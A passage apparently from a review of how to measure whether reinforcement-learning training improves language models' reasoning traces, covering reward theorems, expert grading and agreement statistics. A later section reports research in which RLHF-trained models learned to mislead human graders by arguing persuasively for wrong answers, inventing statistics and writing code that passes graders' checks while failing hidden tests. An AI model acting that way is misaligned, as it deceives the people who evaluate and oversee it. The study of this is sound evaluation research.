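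Wen and colleagues expect b to fall during training, but their proof does not guarantee it. They acknowledge that a model's biases can lead to right answers by coincidence and that training may then reinforce those biases. A different problem arises when the trace does not affect the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* found that models could solve many of its test tasks without writing any reasoning. On such a task, a and b are about equal, so the reward does not favor valid steps.

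Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyze training one step at a time. In their mathematical model, a trace is a series of choices among fixed skills, and a program checks only the final output. They define a skill's task-advantage ratio at each step as the chance of success when the model chooses that skill divided by the chance when it chooses something else. On average, training makes a choice more likely if its ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1.

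Barzilai and colleagues prove that if the right choice has a clear advantage at every step, and every wrong choice has a disadvantage, training finds the right sequence. The number of updates grows roughly with the square of the sequence's length. They think most reasoning problems meet this condition, since a wrong step usually makes a right answer less likely.

On some problems, a partly right solution earns no extra credit. In the parity problem, the model must multiply together a hidden selection from d numbers, each of them 1 or −1. Any wrong selection gives the right product half the time, however close it is to the hidden one. If the starting model chooses at random, the right choice at each step makes a correct product more likely by a factor of only 1 + 1/2^(d−1), which for 20 numbers is an advantage of about one in 500,000.

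Training can also settle on the wrong method. In another of their examples, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits, each a 1 or a 2. The correct method is to write 1 twice, which the checker accepts after either prompt. The checker also accepts "2, 2" if the prompt was 1, so writing 2 twice works half the time.

Suppose the starting model writes 1 with probability q at each step. If it writes 1 first, it succeeds with probability q, the chance that the next digit is also 1. If it writes 2 first, it succeeds with probability (1 − q)/2. Starting with 1 is better only if q is more than 1/3. Below that, training pushes the model toward writing 2 every time, and its success rate stays at 50%.

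This example shows a gap in the theorem by Wen and colleagues. At q = 0.2, 4% of traces are valid and all of these succeed, while only a third of the invalid traces do. So a is 1 and b is about 0.33, which meets the theorem's condition, yet training eliminates the valid traces. This happens because training adjusts the model's choice at each step, not each whole trace separately. Successful traces that write 2 twice outnumber valid ones by eight to one, and each of them makes the model less likely to write 1. Barzilai and colleagues use a simpler algorithm than GRPO, but GRPO's advantage formula leads to the same outcome from this starting point.

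The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect that outcome rewards will often favor valid steps, but researchers have to measure whether they did so in a particular training run.

### Studies that measured validity

The synthetic problems that Puduppully and colleagues studied allow the most reliable measurement. On problems with 15 operations, the longest in training, 0.5% of their model's correct answers had invalid traces. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23, and training for twice as long did not change this. A researcher who checked traces only on problems no longer than those in training would wrongly conclude that a correct answer nearly guarantees a valid trace on longer problems too.

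This model learned by imitation, so the study doesn't measure the effect of outcome rewards. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (*Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, 2025) compared traces before and after outcome-reward training, using a model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. They couldn't verify full validity at scale, so they measured what they call trace coherence. A trace counted as coherent if a judge model (GPT-4o) found no false premise, misapplied rule, arithmetic mistake or formatting error.

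Coherence improved with training. The informative comparison is on problems that both models answered correctly, where the trained model's traces were coherent more often than the starting model's, up to 96% of the time. On problems that only the trained model answered correctly, about 85% of its traces were coherent, compared with 0% for the starting model, but that 0% is true by definition because a trace counted as coherent only if its answer was right.

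Samineni and colleagues warn that coherence is weaker than validity, since a trace can be free of detected errors without being a complete argument. Their judge classified only 57.8% of a human-labeled test set correctly. Half of that set contained no errors, so a judge that always answered "no error" would have scored 50%. They also counted formatting among the errors, which is a problem because formatting is a matter of style.

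### A trap in comparing correct answers

Many studies report the validity of written steps only for correct answers. This suited Uesato and colleagues, who wanted to know how often mistakes remain after wrong answers are filtered out, which is easy with an answer key. But a trained model usually answers more problems correctly than its starting model, and the additional problems tend to be harder, so the two models' validity percentages describe different sets of problems.

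In this invented example, each model attempts 100 easy and 100 hard problems.

| | Easy: valid traces / right answers | Hard: valid traces / right answers | All: valid traces / right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81 / 90 (90%) | 4 / 10 (40%) | 85 / 100 (85%) |
| Trained model | 95 / 100 (95%) | 30 / 60 (50%) | 125 / 160 (78%) |

The share of correct answers with valid traces rose on both easy and hard problems but fell overall, because hard problems, where traces are less often valid, make up more of the trained model's correct answers. The number of problems with both a correct answer and a valid trace rose from 85 to 125. The overall share can also rise without any trace improving, if a model stops solving hard problems on which its traces were poor.

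Wen and colleagues track this kind of percentage during their own training run. For each problem, they calculate the share of right answers that have approved traces, then average the shares over problems. The average rose steadily from the first steps of training. The share is undefined for a problem with no right answers, so the set of problems included in the average can change as the model learns to solve more of them. Calculating the share separately for each problem keeps easy problems with many right answers from dominating the average.

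One remedy is to compare the models only on problems that both solve, as Samineni and colleagues do in the most informative part of their study. This holds the problems fixed, but it leaves out those that only the trained model can solve, which are often the most interesting. Sampling each problem many times also helps, since a single right answer may be luck.

The better remedy is to grade every trace, including those with wrong answers, and to report how many traces fall into each of the four combinations of right or wrong answer and valid or invalid trace. If both models attempt the same problems, these counts give p, a and b directly. Grading the additional traces takes more work.

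### Rewarding the steps themselves

If rewarding answers doesn't guarantee valid steps, one alternative is to reward the steps. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the trade-off. Outcome rewards are reliable when the answer checker is, but they don't show which steps helped. Process rewards score individual steps, but they usually come from another trained network, called a process reward model, which can be biased and can be exploited by the model in training.

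Uesato and colleagues found that step-level feedback reduced trace error. They trained networks to score solutions, then used the scores to guide training and to pick the best of 96 attempts. Surprisingly, the lowest trace error, 3.4%, was achieved with a network that had learned only from whether final answers were right. Its scores matched human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the correctness of the final answers only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the network than working out the answer, and they caution that this may not hold outside mathematics.

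*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) shows why readers should look at the trace measurements themselves. It compares several reward schemes for training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution.

| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
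| None (starting model) | 33% | 56% | 79% |
| Outcome only | 54% | 40% | 77% |
| Process only | 64% | 22% | 64% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61% | 60% | 84% |

Process rewards gave higher accuracy than outcome rewards, as the abstract reports, but the trace figures contradict its claim of "higher step validity". Process rewards alone produced the fewest valid traces and the fewest matching steps, even though they rewarded matching steps. The traces also became much longer than the reference solutions, and GPT-4o found frequent contradictions in them.

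These results are weak evidence about process rewards in general. Each row comes from one training run, and the trace figures come from only 45 questions, so the difference between outcome and process rewards amounts to about eight traces. The starting model's accuracy is also hard to compare with the other accuracy figures, because Palandye and colleagues measured it without asking for written reasoning. Still, the study is a clear example of accuracy rising by 30 points while the measured validity of traces fell by more than half.

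A program that verifies the steps avoids the weaknesses of a learned reward model. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for logic problems, where each step is an explicit inference from stated premises. It reports average improvements of 6.39% and 5.00% over strong baselines for two models on six benchmarks. Showing that the steps improved would require running the same program on traces from before and after training, because a better benchmark score is not enough by itself, even when the training rewarded valid steps.

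### Machine-checked proofs

Some tasks require an argument as the answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that benchmarks with short final answers can give a model full credit without a correct argument. If the model has to write its proof in a formal language, a program can check every inference. Similarly, for software, the programming language Dafny has a verifier that tries to prove that a program meets its specification.

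*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model with outcome rewards from Dafny's verifier. The average reward on problems held out from training rose from 0.022 to 0.581, then fell to 0.539 with further training, while the reward on training problems reached 0.752. Because the model could earn some reward without a complete verification, the researchers also had to check whether it was solving the problems or collecting partial credit through degenerate strategies.

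A complete proof that passes the checker is valid whether the model recalled it, found it after many failed attempts, or worked it out in the trace. A rising rate of verified proofs is therefore good evidence that a model produces more valid arguments, and much better evidence than a rising rate of correct numerical answers. But the trace before the proof is usually ordinary prose, which the checker doesn't examine. As with numerical answers, a model can write a confused or mistaken trace and still follow it with a correct proof.

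## Blinded ratings by human experts

Specialists can assess the prose before a proof, which a proof checker ignores. In a blinded rating study, they score written reasoning without knowing which model produced it, so their opinion of the model doesn't affect the score. Higher scores for a trained model than for its starting model would be good evidence of better reasoning, provided that the specialists applied a consistent standard and couldn't recognize either model by its style.

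### How a rating study works

To find out whether training improved a model's traces, researchers can run the starting model and the trained model on the same problems with the same settings. If this produces more traces than experts can read, they draw a random sample. In *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought reasoning in large language models for thyroid ultrasound interpretation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,400 responses from four models and used a fixed random seed to select 240 for grading.

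The researchers then remove the model names and shuffle the traces. Shuffling matters because graders get tired and their standards drift. If graders read all the starting model's traces in the first week and all the trained model's in the second, a shift in their standards would look like a difference between the models.

Graders also need a rubric that tells them what to look for and how to score it. In the largest study of this kind, *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges grade 5,062 proofs by six models. All the judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. For each proof, a judge saw the problem, an official solution if there was one, and the proof without the model's name, then marked it correct or incorrect and wrote a justification. The guidelines specified how many omissions and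 small mistakes a correct proof could contain.

Judges could abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a proof too convoluted. This avoids forced guesses, but if judges abstain more often on one version's most convoluted traces, the remaining traces make that version look better. Researchers should therefore report abstentions separately for each version.

In a pilot study, four experienced judges graded about 300 proofs, and the researchers rewrote any instructions that proved ambiguous. Over the whole project, two judges independently graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions would not have fixed.

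Dekoninck and colleagues used the 90.4% agreement between two judges to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. If each judge errs independently with probability e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Setting this equal to 0.904 gives e ≈ 5%. The true error rate may be higher, because both judges can miss the same subtle flaw and agree on the wrong verdict.

In *Comparative performance of nine large language models on professional Parkinson's disease tasks*, two specialists scored every response and a third adjudicated their disagreements. Adjudication produces one score per response, but researchers have to calculate agreement from the original scores, because adjudication removes the disagreements. Some studies don't calculate agreement, including *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, in which four blinded neurologists scored each model's output. Without that measure, a reader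 can't tell whether the four applied the same standard.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they are careless. Suppose they judge the same 100 traces, with these results:

| | Grader B accepts | Grader B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A accepts | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Grader A rejects | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

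They agree on 85 traces. But if A accepted 88% at random and B accepted 87% at random, they would still agree on 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13, or about 78%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the graders get beyond this level:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.850 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) ≈ 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If each grader had accepted half of the traces, the same 85% agreement would have given a κ of 0.70.

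The low value reflects real disagreement between the graders. Of the 20 traces that at least one grader rejected, both rejected only five. The graders rejected similar numbers of traces, 12 and 13, but mostly different ones.

Nearly the same thing happened in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024). Two physicians scored the diagnostic tests that o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, proposed for published medical cases. They agreed on 113 of 132 cases (86%), but kappa was only 0.28 because the great majority of the proposals got the top score. In the same paper, two physicians scored the model's lists of possible diagnoses and agreed slightly less often, on 84% of cases, yet kappa was 0.66.

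Kappa can fall after training just because the model got better. Suppose two graders each misjudge 5% of traces, independently. If half of the traces are valid, the graders agree 90.5% of the time and kappa is 0.81. If training raises the share of valid traces to 95%, they still agree 90.5% of the time, but kappa drops to 0.45. Researchers should therefore publish the full table of verdicts for each version of the model along with kappa. For the Open Proof Corpus, where 43% of the proofs were correct, 90.4% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.80, assuming that the double-graded proofs were typical.

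### What doctors agree on

Medical educators grade doctors' notes on the Revised-IDEA scale, which many medical studies also use. It awards up to four points for a summary of the case and up to two each for a list of possible diagnoses, an explanation of the leading one, and a discussion of the alternatives. In *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* (Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues, 2025), two raters scored 76 notes by residents and agreed well, although the researchers had merged the scores for the leading diagnosis and the alternatives into one.

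Brodeur and colleagues had two physicians use the scale to score 80 responses that o1-preview wrote for teaching cases. The physicians agreed on 79 of them (κ = 0.89) and gave 78 a perfect score. In an earlier study of the same cases, GPT-4 got a perfect score on 47 of 80 and experienced physicians got one on 28.

A scale on which a model already gets nearly every point can't show whether further training helps. This scale also rewards some features that a model could learn as style. To get full marks for the list of diagnoses, the writer must say explicitly which are more likely, so a model could gain a point by starting to rank its list, without weighing the evidence any differently. High scores don't guarantee accurate diagnoses either. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports scores on an adapted version of the scale for traces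 from 17 models. GPT-OSS 120B averaged 8.90 out of 10, although its diagnostic accuracy of 56.4% was below the median.

*Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2026) divided nine kidney cases into nine steps, from summarizing the patient to planning for a sudden decline. Four nephrologists, blinded to the source of the answers, gave each step 0, 1 or 2 points. The four models did best at summarizing the case and updating the diagnosis, and worst at listing possible diagnoses and planning treatment. For example, the models failed to adapt their treatment plans adequately when one patient developed a rare infection.

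The nephrologists often disagreed, however. For numerical scores, researchers usually report an intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the texts. Here it was 0.36, and that describes the average of four graders, which is more reliable than any one of them. If R is the ICC for the average of k graders, the value for a single grader is

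r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

which in this case is about 0.12. Random disagreement of this kind tends to average out over many ratings, and Yano and colleagues did find a statistically significant difference between models. But averaging doesn't help if the graders have different ideas of what good reasoning is.

That may have happened in *Intelligence without intuition* (Knauer, Kalmring and Rodner, 2026), where five physiotherapy lecturers rated three models' advice on low-back pain. The ICC for the average of all five raters was 0.12 overall and 0.00 for conceptual reasoning, which was the main outcome and had the most explicit instructions. Knauer and colleagues suggest that the raters applied inconsistent criteria and that physiotherapists disagree about how to treat back pain. The models' answers may also have differed little in quality. Median scores were all 8 or 9 out of 10, and the ICC,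 like kappa, falls when nearly every text deserves the same score.

A grader's experience may affect ratings too. Zhang and colleagues asked three radiologists to rate how clinically realistic each model's reasoning was, from 0 to 5. The radiologist with one year of experience gave Grok-3 a median of 5.0, the one with five years gave it 3.5, and the one with ten years gave it 4.0. For the other three models, the radiologists' ratings didn't differ significantly. A less experienced doctor may be easier to impress, but with only one radiologist at each level, we can't tell whether the difference comes from experience or personal taste.

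The same ratings show that experts don't always rate a more accurate model higher. OpenAI's o3 put 91% of nodules in the right risk category and DeepSeek-R1 put 79%, but both got a median rating of 3. Zhang and colleagues note that o3 often skipped intermediate steps. The radiologists may have correctly penalized incomplete arguments, or they may have preferred longer ones, since o3 wrote the shortest explanations of the four.

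### Validating a rubric in law and ethics

Graders agree more easily when a rubric breaks a judgment into small, specific questions. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, built such rubrics from Korean court decisions. In one case, a family sued an insurer over a death. The insurer's liability depended on whether the death was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident, and whether it was external depended on its cause. The rubric arranges these questions as a tree, and for each one graders record whether the model addressed it and whether it reached the court's conclusion.

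Seven lawyers worked in two groups that weren't allowed to communicate. Both groups graded the same responses to 44 problems, covering 300 issues. Their scores agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 (another statistic on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). But alpha measures agreement on the total score out of 10, and five of those points depend only on whether the model predicted the court's final order, so agreement about the reasoning could be lower. The rubric also measures agreement with the court, so a sound argument that no one raised at the trial gets no points.

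Ethical questions often have no agreed answer to check against, so a good rubric has to reward a strong argument for either side. *MOREBENCH* (2025) tests for this. Its 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas and weighted each criterion from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for an essential consideration. Two experts independently checked models' responses against the criteria and agreed with a kappa of 0.75.

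To validate the rubrics, six experts wrote weak, middling and strong arguments for a randomly assigned conclusion in each of 30 dilemmas. Five others wrote strong arguments for the opposite conclusion. A judge model, rather than a person, scored the arguments using the rubrics. The scores separated the three levels of quality, and strong arguments for opposite conclusions had nearly the same average scores, 0.53 and 0.55. With only 30 dilemmas, the test could have missed a small bias.

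This is a better check than most rubrics get, but it doesn't compare the same argument written in two styles, which is the comparison that matters most for claims about training. About 13% of the criteria reward a "clear process", meaning explicit, systematic reasoning, and a model could meet some of them by adding headings and signposts.

The table summarizes the human grading in these studies.

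| Study | Graders | What they graded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | 13 former competitors | Proofs by six models | 90.4% (κ ≈ 0.80) |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 2 physicians | Written diagnoses by o1-preview | κ = 0.89 |
| Yano and colleagues | 4 nephrologists | Answers at nine steps by four models | ICC 0.36 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 radiologists | Reasoning text by four models | ICC 0.63 |
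| Knauer and colleagues | 5 physiotherapists | Step-by-step summaries by three models | ICC 0.12 |
| Lee and colleagues | 7 lawyers in two groups | Legal analyses by 12 models | α = 0.87 |
| *MOREBENCH* | 2 experts per response | Responses by three models | κ = 0.75 |

The agreement figures aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different statistics and each statistic depends on how varied the texts were. The kind of text also differed, and in several studies the experts graded answers or summaries that a model wrote for a reader, which may be more orderly than the reasoning trace that came before them.

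### Comparing models is not comparing training

In these seven studies and the Parkinson's and neurology studies, experts graded finished models from different developers or generations. None of the nine had experts grade the same model before and after training, so they can't establish what training did.

Suppose model A would have scored s₁ before its reasoning training and model B would have scored s₂, and that training added t₁ and t₂. A study of the finished models measures only

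(s₂ − s₁) + (t₂ − t₁)

If B is rated one point higher than A after training, B's training may have been better, or B may have started two points ahead and gained one point less. Better graders and larger samples measure the final gap more precisely, but they can't show how much of it existed before training.

The comparison between o1-preview and GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of training o1-preview to reason at length before answering. The two models may also differ in size and earlier training data, and the GPT-4 scores came from a previous study. *X-Intelligence 3.0* (2025) has a similar problem. Three experts with doctorates preferred the developers' two further-trained models, each with 32 billion parameters, over the much larger DeepSeek-R1. But the experts might have preferred the smaller models even before the extra training.

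A few studies come closer, but each lacks something different. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) compares 50 matched pairs of outputs from a starting model and its fine-tuned version, unlabeled and in random order. The fine-tuned version won 78% of the comparisons on clinical reasoning and 92% on medical knowledge. However, the grader was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, not a human expert. The fine-tuned version's reasoning was also more detailed, which may have influenced the verdicts.

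*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) has GPT-4.1, acting as an expert, rate a model at successive checkpoints, because human grading would have taken too much time and labor. The ratings rose slightly, leveled off and then dipped. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) uses a judge model to score chess reasoning from different stages of training, and involves people only to check the judge. One expert's scores for 96 traces correlated at 0.57 with the judge's.

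Lee and colleagues also trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, with their legal rubric as the reward. Afterward it reached correct conclusions more often but addressed fewer of the relevant issues. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed the drop in issues addressed. However, the scores came from a judge model, which tended to be more lenient than the lawyers.

In *AI University* (2025), four advanced users clearly preferred a fine-tuned engineering assistant to its starting model, but they were judging answers to students' questions, not reasoning. *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models* reports median Revised-IDEA scores of 8.5 for a "trained GPT-4" and 7.5 for ordinary GPT-4, with ten responses each. However, "trained" can mean that someone gave the model reference material, which doesn't change the model.

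On a small scale, people have also read traces from before and after training. Yue and colleagues read the traces behind correct answers to a few dozen hard problems, and Kou and colleagues had annotators label individual sentences. Neither study had blinded experts rate whole traces.

Such a study is expensive but not prohibitively so. The seven Korean lawyers spent a total of 12.78 hours grading 44 responses twice, at about $187 an hour, or roughly $2,400 in all. At that rate, double-grading 100 responses from each of two versions of a model would cost about $11,000. The comparison would show whether the graded reasoning improved, but it would also take a control run to find out which part of the training was responsible.

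### When graders recognize the model

Judges may still recognize a model by its writing after its name is removed. In the Open Proof Corpus, 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and o3 wrote 109 of those 114. A judge who had noticed this could identify o3 from that statement alone. In the thyroid study, the median length of Grok-3's explanations on one task was 4,751 words and o3's was 157, so anyone who had read a few of each could have told them apart.

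Blinding is especially likely to fail in comparisons before and after training, because training often changes how a model writes. R1-Zero's answers became much longer, and OLMo-3 wrote "wait" far more often. Even graders who don't know either model will notice after a dozen traces that there are two kinds, and they may guess that the longer, more self-critical kind came from the trained model.

If a grader can recognize the trained version, even a modest expectation that training helps can produce a convincing false result. Suppose she compares 200 pairs of traces in which the model reasons equally well before and after training. She recognizes the trained version in 80% of the pairs, and in a quarter of those she picks it because she expects it to be better. She chooses at random in all the other pairs. On average, she will prefer the trained version in 20% + 40% = 60% of the pairs, or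 120 of 200. Random choices alone would favor it that strongly less than 1% of the time. Grading more pairs would tend to make this false result more statistically significant.

Blinding removes only the bias that comes from graders' expectations. A grader who doesn't know where a trace came from may still prefer it because it is persuasively written.

### Remedies and what they can damage

One remedy is to rewrite both versions in a shared format. Brodeur and colleagues did this in a separate experiment, in which two physicians and two models listed possible diagnoses for 79 emergency-room patients at three points in their care. A program extracted the diagnoses, a language model spelled out the abbreviations, and the researchers kept the top five as a ranked list. A third physician then compared 100 rewritten lists with the originals. The meaning was the same in 99, but one list of diagnoses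 had become a list of follow-up tests.

The two physicians who graded the lists also guessed whether a person or a model had written each one. Both answered "can't tell" about 84% of the time, and the paper calls the blinding successful. One grader guessed correctly 14.8% of the time and the other 2.7%. If these are percentages of all the lists, the first grader guessed on 16.5% of them and was right about nine times in ten. The rewriting hid the source of most lists, but this grader could apparently still recognize some.

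A ranked list of diagnoses contains no argument, which makes it easy to standardize but also means that this experiment compared diagnoses and not reasoning. Rewriting a reasoning trace is riskier. In the earlier example, a model calculated a hypotenuse as 16 and later used 13 without comment. A rewriter asked for clear prose might drop the 16 and turn an invalid trace into a valid one. If the starting model's traces are messier, repairs like this would probably help it more than the trained model and so hide a real improvement. A rewriter can also introduce errors. Researchers who use this method need someone to compare a sample of the rewritten traces with the originals, step by step, for both versions of the model.

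Another remedy is to match the traces for length. Researchers can grade only pairs of similar length, but those pairs may be unusual. If the trained model normally writes much more, its short traces will come mostly from easy problems. Researchers can also shorten the longer trace, but this can remove steps essential to the argument.

*MOREBENCH* instead adjusts for length by multiplying a model's average score by 1,000 and dividing by its average response length in characters. The largest model came first in four of five model families with this correction, and in none without it. But the formula treats every extra character as padding. If training raised a model's average score from 0.40 to 0.60 and its average length from 1,000 to 2,000 characters, the corrected score would fall from 0.40 to 0.30, even if the added text were all useful checks. It is better to report results with and without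 a correction, since a gain that appears in both is unlikely to come from length alone.

Asking graders to guess the source shows whether the blinding worked, without changing the text. Researchers should ask for the guesses only after all the scores are final, because graders who know they will have to guess may start looking for stylistic clues.

If training improved the reasoning, a grader could identify the trained version by assuming that it wrote the better trace, so accurate guesses don't prove that the scores are biased. Researchers can ask graders to explain each guess. A grader who writes "it keeps saying wait" recognized the style, while one who writes "it tested the roots in the original equation" may have recognized better reasoning.

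## How persuasive writing misleads human graders and judge models

If training makes a model write more persuasively, graders can rate it higher, even in blinded evaluations, when its answers and arguments are no better. Experiments have found this error in both human graders and judge models.

### Training on approval

In 2024 the most popular way to refine a language model was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's outputs, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the model then learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how this training affected people's ability to grade the model. (They are not the group that proposed CoT-Pass@K.)

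The researchers gave two tasks to models with 7 billion parameters. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. The researchers checked the choices against an answer key and the programs against an average of 34 tests per problem.

The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments and once with one trained on users' general preferences between chatbots. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Because graders mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule matched the graders' verdicts almost as well as the graders' verdicts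 matched each other.

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, graded the answers. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten computer science and engineering students graded the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it. The graders didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Graders' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
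|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. After the first kind of training, the graders did worse than random guessing. The last column covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so differences in correctness don't affect the comparison.

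Graders spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard. The starting model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which alerted graders to the error. The trained model argued consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so graders stopped trying to read them and relied on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test its grader wrote but 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's attempt.

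When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled graders far less often. Outcome-reward training therefore lacks RLHF's direct incentive to persuade. Adding a stage of training on human preferences or a judge model's scores brings that incentive back.

These models were small, and the graders were rushed. Specialists who spent an afternoon on each trace would presumably catch more errors, but they too might prefer a format that doesn't help them.

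### Formats that people prefer

Layout alone can also make a trace more appealing. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats and kept only those it solved correctly in all six. They then inserted a single error into some of the traces and asked 50 people, recruited through university classes, to find it.

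In the most popular format, the model states a plan and then carries it out. Participants located the inserted error in 57.1% of the faulty traces in this format, compared with 95.5% for ordinary step-by-step traces. They wrongly reported an error in 19.2% of the sound traces in this format, compared with 7.7% for step-by-step traces.

The preference was slight, with 13 people choosing the planned format and 11 the ordinary one. Each participant checked only one trace per format, so the difference in wrongly reported errors probably amounts to about three traces. The gap in finding real errors is harder to dismiss, but the formats also differed in length and wording, and an error may be easier to hide in some than in others.

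People were partly right about which format helped them. They most often said errors were easy to locate when the model broke the problem into smaller ones, and that format had the second-best rate of located errors (90.5%). But it also had the highest rate of errors reported in sound traces (20.8%). Lim and colleagues conclude that a format people like doesn't necessarily help them check the reasoning. Training a model to announce its plans might therefore win it more votes while making its mistakes harder to find.

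### Telling leniency from poor judgment

When graders approve more wrong solutions, they may have become more lenient or worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates these two explanations.

Suppose a grader gives each solution a score for how sound it seems and approves every solution that scores above a cutoff. Correct solutions score higher on average than incorrect ones, but the two groups overlap. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, two quantities describe the grader's performance. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a negative value means the grader is lenient.

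Both quantities can be calculated from two percentages. If H is the share of right solutions that the grader approves and F is the share of wrong ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

In the invented example below, graders approve 55% of a starting model's solutions. After training they approve 65%, for one of three different reasons.

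| | Solutions that are right | H | F | Approval | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 80% | 30% | 55% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Trained, all solutions more persuasive | 50% | 88% | 42% | 65% | 1.38 | −0.49 |
| Trained, wrong solutions better disguised | 50% | 80% | 50% | 65% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Trained, more solutions right | 70% | 80% | 30% | 65% | 1.37 | −0.16 |

In the second row, the graders tell correct answers from incorrect ones as well as before, but they approve more of both. In the third, they have lost some of that ability. The model improved only in the last row, where the graders behave exactly as they did at the start. A study that reports only approval can't distinguish these cases.

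The measured criterion can loosen without graders consciously lowering their standards. If training makes every solution look a little sounder, more solutions will clear the same cutoff, and the formulas will give the same result as if the cutoff had dropped.

To calculate H and F, researchers need correctness labels that don't come from the graders. For a claim about reasoning, these labels must reflect whether the trace is valid, not just whether the answer matches a key. Researchers can get such labels by taking valid traces and breaking a step in some of them, as Lim and colleagues did.

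Wen and colleagues don't report d′, but their figures show roughly which row their graders belong in. If s is the share of right outputs, then

approval = s·H + (1 − s)·F

error rate = s·(1 − H) + (1 − s)·F

Approval minus the error rate equals s·(2H − 1), so if s stays the same, H can rise only if approval rises by more than the error rate does. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, so H hardly changed, and almost all of the new approvals went to wrong programs. With the reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments, approval rose by 6.0 points and the error rate by 15.6, so graders must have approved fewer right answers than before. With the general reward model, H rose slightly, but most of the new approvals still went to wrong answers. This is close to the third row of the invented example. The graders had become worse at judging the model, which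 is more serious than leniency because a stricter cutoff wouldn't fix it.

### Explanations make judge models lenient

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, applied signal detection theory to 14 judge models. The judges had to decide whether proposed answers to questions about images, such as charts and medical scans, were correct. For the same image, question and answer, the researchers changed only the accompanying explanation.

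Without an explanation, the judges approved an average of 77% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones. When they also saw the reasoning a model had written to reach each answer, they approved 88% and 71%. The explanations made the judges more lenient (the average criterion fell by 0.45) but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the average d′ rose by less than 0.1, a change too small to distinguish from zero).

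The judges' overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, because they approved more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and the two changes nearly canceled out. Researchers who validate a judge by its accuracy alone could easily miss such a shift.

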